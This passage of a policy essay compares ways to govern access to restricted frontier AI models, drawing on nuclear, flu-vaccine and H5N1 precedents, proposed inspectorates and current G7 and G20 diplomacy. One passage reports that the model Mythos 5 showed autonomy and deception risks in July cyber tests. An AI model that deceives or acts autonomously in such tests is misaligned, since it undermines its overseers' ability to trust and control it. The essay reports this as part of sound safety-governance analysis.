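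Allies proposed something similar within days of the June order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's models. The Next Web's *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models* reports that representatives of several G7 countries raised the idea with the US commerce secretary as their summit opened in Evian. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) describes a scheme for a limited number of partners, and Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026) reports that the French president led the talks.

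The National's *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs* (2026) adds that the partners could be countries or companies. This matters because a government given access for its country can pass it on to a water company that US officials do not know. The supporters also had different aims. Unnamed sources presented the scheme as a way to stay ahead of China, while German Chancellor Friedrich Merz said the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

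The G7 leaders did not settle on a scheme. Their joint statement promised closer coordination and asked officials to study the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs (techpartner.news, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026). At a closed lunch, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to shape international rules, and OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed an international testing forum. *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports no binding commitments.

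A club would be weaker for AI than the nuclear precedent suggests. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to build and easy to count, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights. The NSG's founders also included the main rival of the United States at the time, the Soviet Union. A G7 club would leave out China, so it could not have stopped Moonshot from publishing Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once a model that capable is public, the club controls only access to its members' own products.

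### A bargain of access for cooperation

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), which needed them to track the virus and prepare vaccines. Indonesia had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without its permission. It objected that poor countries supplied viruses for free and then could not afford the vaccines made from them. Withholding samples put other countries at risk, but it also got them to negotiate.

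The result was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO's member states adopted in May 2011. Countries agreed to share samples quickly, and vaccine makers that want the samples sign a contract with WHO. Each maker chooses at least two commitments from a list, such as donating at least 10% of its pandemic vaccine as it comes off the production line, or reserving at least 10% for WHO at an affordable price. Companies that use WHO's laboratory network also pay half its running costs. The framework is not a treaty, but the contracts are binding, so WHO can hold companies to commitments that a treaty among states could impose on them only indirectly.

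WHO records where samples go, which helps it notice when a company has taken one without signing the contract. But a company that can make a vaccine from a published genetic sequence doesn't need the physical sample, so it may never have to sign. This gap would be much wider for downloadable AI models, because no contract would cover the copies.

Several proposals would share the benefits of AI with poorer states. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes French plans for a €500 million fund for public-interest AI and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. The agency Belfield proposes would help its members gain skills, computing power and access to frontier models, as the IAEA helps states use nuclear energy. These plans would be useful, but most resemble aid, which a donor can cut, whereas in the influenza bargain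 each side had something the other needed.

Poorer states have less to bargain with over AI than over flu vaccines, because developers do not need their virus samples to train a model. But the IMF has warned that attackers may target regions with weak defences, so the first evidence of a new attack method may come from a bank or ministry in a small state. Developers and richer governments would want that evidence quickly. A state could promise to report serious attacks within a day and share the records. In return, its national response team would get access to a restricted model and help using it.

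A 10% share of Anthropic's $100 million in Glasswing credits would be $10 million. Divided equally among the 118 countries outside the main discussions on AI governance, that would give each about $85,000, enough for four searches like the one that found the OpenBSD bug. Four searches is a modest number, and each country would still need people to repair what the model found, so credits alone would be of limited value to a country with few engineers.

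It is also discouraging that states took four years to agree on the framework. Contracts signed in advance can take effect on the day a developer restricts a model, but negotiations that only begin that day will probably finish too late.

### An independent gatekeeper

In 2011 two research teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of H5N1 that could spread between ferrets through the air. That December a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details someone would need to repeat the work. US officials would set up a system to share those details only with scientists who had a legitimate need for them.

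The plan to share the full details of the two H5N1 papers only with selected scientists could not be carried out. No institution was ready to hold the information, and governments had not agreed who should qualify. Many of the scientists with the strongest claim to it worked in countries where the virus was circulating, and some of those countries were poor or on bad terms with the United States. American export rules exempted research meant for open publication, so withholding the details could have meant that foreign colleagues needed licences to receive them. Freedom of information law might have required officials to release documents they held. Reviewers and colleagues had already seen the manuscripts. In February 2012 a WHO meeting concluded that restricted sharing was not practical in the time available, and the journals published both papers in full that spring and summer.

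AI developers have solved part of this problem, because users of a hosted model never receive the model file, whereas a scientist who has read a method can repeat it to anyone. Restricted access is therefore more likely to work for AI models than the case of the H5N1 papers suggests. The case is still a good guide to the argument over who has a legitimate need. That argument was unresolved when the papers came out, and it would be just as hard to settle for a hospital in Iran or a laboratory in Russia seeking access to a model.

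At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together private and public organisations might, in the medium term, be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects like this one. It did not say that the body would choose who could use its models, so the body could be limited to coordinating the work of finding and fixing flaws while Anthropic still controlled access. Six months later, the company opened its expanded Cyber Verification Program with no such body in charge.

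A true gatekeeper would decide on applications, and the developer would carry out its decisions. The developer should keep the power to suspend an account at once, since it sees suspicious activity first, but the gatekeeper would review each suspension. To catch a developer that gives a favoured customer access without approval, the gatekeeper would need to compare its approvals with the full list of accounts able to use the model. Several developers could fund the gatekeeper through a fixed levy, so that no single developer could cut its budget after an unwelcome decision.

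Such a body could handle an application in days once it had staff and rules. It would still depend on two parties that the H5N1 researchers, who wanted to publish, did not control. The private company that owns the model can withdraw from the scheme, and the company's home government can override both the company and the body. Moving the gatekeeper to Geneva would do little to prevent an override, because an order like the one in June goes to the company.

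### An international inspectorate

States founded the IAEA in 1957 to promote civil nuclear energy and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. A state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check the declaration using measurements, seals and cameras. They look for small losses, since the agency treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. The agency cannot punish a state that cheats, but its board can report the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

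Nuclear inspections expanded slowly. Belfield notes that the first rules covered only research and small power reactors, and that states didn't settle the model agreement for broader inspections until the early 1970s. Even then, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared elsewhere. Inspectors uncovered the programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and in 1997 states responded with a stronger agreement that lets inspectors ask about more activities and visit more places. An AI inspectorate would probably make similar mistakes, but models would change much faster than the rules.

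Belfield proposes four institutions that support one another:

- **National regulation** would require risk assessments before the largest training runs, stronger security and independent tests. Regulators could eventually decide whether to authorise a release.
- **An International AI Agency** would set common standards, check compliance, and help members gain access to AI and its benefits.
- **A Secure Chips Agreement** would allow large exports of the best AI chips only to states that met the agency's standards.
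- **An allied partnership** of governments and companies, led by the United States, would train the most advanced models in secure facilities.

The chips give states a reason to comply. They go out of date quickly, so a state cannot stockpile enough to ignore the rules for long, and few companies can make them. Belfield points out that each dual-use item on the NSG's lists has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies. A register of the chips could begin with reports from six companies. Inspectors could send a chip a coded challenge and time its reply to check whether it was where its owner claimed. Some supplier countries are already working together on related problems, according to *Japan, U.S., Britain, Others to Boost AI Supply Chain Security* (2026).

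Belfield also discusses chips that start a training run only after every party has approved it. This would give each party a veto, and so a real share in the decision. A country could use its veto to stop a model, but not to gain access that the others refuse.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty that would require close oversight of any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. The institutes now depend on developers' consent, so this power would be new.

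Choosing a threshold is difficult. Scholefield and colleagues list proposals for international thresholds that range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. By Belfield's figures, the lowest would have covered GPT-2, which took about 2 × 10^21. Belfield treats 10^26 as the emerging standard, which GPT-4 did not reach. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26. A threshold at that level would not have covered those models. Belfield had warned that large improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for these institutions.

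Revising the threshold regularly would help if it were done often enough. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every six months, a threshold reviewed once a year would be four times too high by the next review. A treaty could also use tests of dangerous abilities, but the science of testing is immature. The biosecurity researcher Luca Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. Righetti would therefore look for tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Others want developers to prove that their models are safe. Because many tests will be inconclusive, an institute with the power to pause development would need to know which side has the burden of proof.

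Nuclear inspectors can detect missing plutonium because the stock no longer matches the records. This method can't detect a stolen AI model, because the thief takes a copy and leaves the original in place. Inspectors can avoid this problem by checking chips to monitor how developers train models, but these checks don't show whom a developer has admitted to a partner programme or why it refused someone. An inspectorate would need the company's admission records to find that out.

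Politics is at least as large an obstacle. The US government, which tried in September to delay AISI's tests of American models, is unlikely to let a foreign institute halt the development of those models. Belfield thought an agency of US allies was more likely than one that included China, and the allied agency would have had no authority over Moonshot.

A crisis could speed up international agreement. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, recommends that governments prepare treaty texts in advance so they can adopt them quickly after an AI disaster. The response to Chernobyl supports this advice. States adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents five months after the accident of 26 April 1986, and the IAEA had already published guidelines on the subject the year before. But the convention mainly required states to warn one another,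 which is much easier to accept than inspections.

### Building models together

*Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, August 2026) argues that countries such as Sweden should stop choosing between depending on foreign models and doing without them. It proposes that mid-sized economies in Europe and elsewhere pool computing power, energy, researchers and data to build their own frontier models. A few countries would start, and others could join as the shared institutions matured. The idea has some diplomatic support, since Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to cooperate.

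Members would be sure of access to their own models, whatever Washington decided. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey care at least as much about how developers train and test. They point out that Mythos 5, which European officials were eager to get, behaved alarmingly in cyber tests in July. AISI said this was the first time it had seen risks from autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Unlike a country that only buys access, a partner could change the training that leads to such behaviour, though Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey accept that shared ownership would not automatically make a model safe.

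The proposal's main weakness is hardware. Europe has about a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and the proposal forecasts that a substantial gap will remain through 2030. New methods let data centres in different countries work on one training run, but nobody has demonstrated the most attractive of them at the scale of the largest models. The partners would still have to buy chips. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend shared projects as one protection among several, which therefore seems more realistic than relying on a partnership alone.

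Mid-sized states have done something like this before. In 1970 Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to enrich uranium together, which reduced their reliance on American supply. A few years later Abdul Qadeer Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan that helped it build nuclear weapons. A partnership that trained one model in five countries would have more sites to protect and more staff to vet. If it succeeded, it would become one more supplier deciding which outsiders could use a dangerous model.

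### How the arrangements compare

The entries for AI are judgements based on the precedents and proposals.

| Arrangement | Who decides | Who is bound | What excluded countries receive | How cheating is found | How fast it can act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier club | Members, usually by consensus | Members, through their own laws | Whatever members choose to share | Members compare refusals and intelligence | Weeks once it exists |
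| Access for cooperation | Negotiators, who fix the terms in advance | States and companies that sign | A promised share | Records of who received what | At once if contracts exist, otherwise years |
| Independent gatekeeper | A board outside the company | Developers that join | A fair hearing, but no guaranteed place | Checks of accounts against approvals | Days for each application once it exists |
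| Inspectorate | Member states and their inspectors | States that ratify, and their companies | Some assurance about safety, and perhaps technical help | Chip records, audits and visits | Years, unless a crisis speeds up agreement |
| Joint model-building | Partner governments | The partners | Nothing, unless the partners share | Partners audit one another | Years |

A gatekeeper with contracts already in place is the most promising of these options for a model that attackers may match within six months. It could decide quickly, and the contracts could reserve places for countries that would lose out in an open competition. An inspectorate is better suited to longer-lasting dangers, such as biological ones, and to checking how developers train models. A supplier club is the easiest to set up but offers the least to excluded countries, and their exclusion is the reason for sharing the decision.

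### Where diplomacy stands

Britain has the most ambitious public plan. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four "guardrails" for a Manchester Compact, which Britain wants to agree during its G20 presidency in 2027. People should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check their work, and AI should serve the public and stay "out of the hands of bad actors". The last guardrail could justify restricting a model, but none of the four covers who should choose its users. AISI is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries.

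Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the government will seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law at home. This gives Burnham flexibility in negotiations, but Britain will be asking others to accept rules it has not yet imposed on itself. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs the support of both the United States and China.

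By contrast, American officials planned to press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026). In September, G20 ministers agreed to *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026), which call on members to develop their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussion. A Manchester Compact that relied on existing institutes would be easier to reconcile with these principles than one that set up an agency.

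The G7 has mostly produced voluntary rules. Its Hiroshima Process, which began under Japan's presidency in 2023, led to a code of conduct for developers. CEPA describes Japan as leading a G7 project on AI safety. G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models at an online meeting on 20 October 2026. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the chair's statement left open the possibility of a specialist high-level group. Such a group could take up the trusted partner idea from June if members wanted.

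Japan's position shows that a government can support international cooperation on AI without supporting international rules. *Takaichi Seeks Int'l AI Cooperation at France-Hosted Meeting* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi appealed in November for countries to work together. But *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that she did not sign the meeting's final document.

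Relations between the United States and China have improved a little since July, when Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) briefed participants in a policy dialogue. In September, Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reported that Washington had announced regular talks and a channel for AI incidents. After the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front*. The incident channel could help if someone stole a restricted model, but it would not give anyone outside a model's home country a say in who uses it.

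Companies have moved faster than governments, but on less demanding terms. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles after about two months of negotiation. The principles are pledges on responsible development that began with a meeting hosted by King Charles III.

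Anthropic has also drafted legislation for the US Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it showed a court an imminent catastrophic risk. This requirement would have protected Anthropic from an order like the one in June and given judges a part in the decision. Safety advocates objected that the bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, so a developer might be able to choose a friendly one. Anthropic said it would rewrite a provision that overrode some state laws. A foreign hospital would gain from a more predictable American process, but it would have no vote on the bill and probably no standing to use it.

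### Steps possible without a treaty

Developers can do several useful things while these negotiations continue, and none of them needs a new law.

Developers can begin by publishing their access rules in a common format. If Anthropic and OpenAI used the same headings and reported approvals and refusals by country, a response team in Kenya could see where it had a better chance of approval, and researchers could see whether similar applicants got similar answers. Countries with very few applicants could be grouped by region so that the figures did not identify anyone.

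An appeal panel would cost little compared with the credits these companies give away. It might have three members for each case, with at least one from outside the United States and none with a financial interest in the developer. It should decide within two weeks, so that an appeal does not use up much of the head start. The panel would see the application and the reasons for refusal but would not need access to the model. It could recommend that the company admit the applicant, offer a lower tier of access or uphold the refusal. A company that rejected the recommendation would have to publish its reasons.

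The earlier vetting example illustrates the benefits and risks of appeals. Out of 10,000 applicants, the check wrongly refused 990 honest ones and correctly refused 90 attackers. Suppose half of each group appeals, and the panel admits 80% of the honest appellants and, by mistake, 10% of the attackers. The panel would then let in 396 more defenders and four or five more attackers. That might be acceptable for a tool that suggests repairs but not for one that attacks power grids, so the panel should be stricter in the higher tiers.

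Developers should also reserve places for international evaluators. At least three government institutes outside the developer's home country could get 20 working days to test each restricted model before partners get access, unless an emergency makes that impossible. One of these places could rotate among institutes from countries with few or no partners. CEPA lists Kenya and Brazil among the countries that now have institutes. An inexperienced institute could begin by testing alongside AISI, in an environment the developer controls.

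A developer's home government can still interfere with institutes' early access. AISI has kept its access for now, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*, but a later administration could reverse that. A developer should therefore ask officials once a year to approve the whole list of institutes, instead of asking model by model. If officials then blocked an institute, the developer could say so, and other governments would know that the company had not chosen to skip the test.

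Notifying affected states would be the easiest step to agree on, as it was after Chernobyl. On the day it restricts a model, a developer could tell national cyber-response teams what the danger is, which types of system are most at risk and how to apply for access. It could warn them again within 24 hours if someone stole the model or took over an account with access to it. Details of unrepaired flaws should still go only to the people who can fix them. Notice should also cover the withdrawal of access, because a hospital that has built its defences around a hosted model needs time to replace it. A developer cannot promise to disobey its own government if ordered to cut off access, but it can promise to tell customers at once what the order covers and when their access will end.
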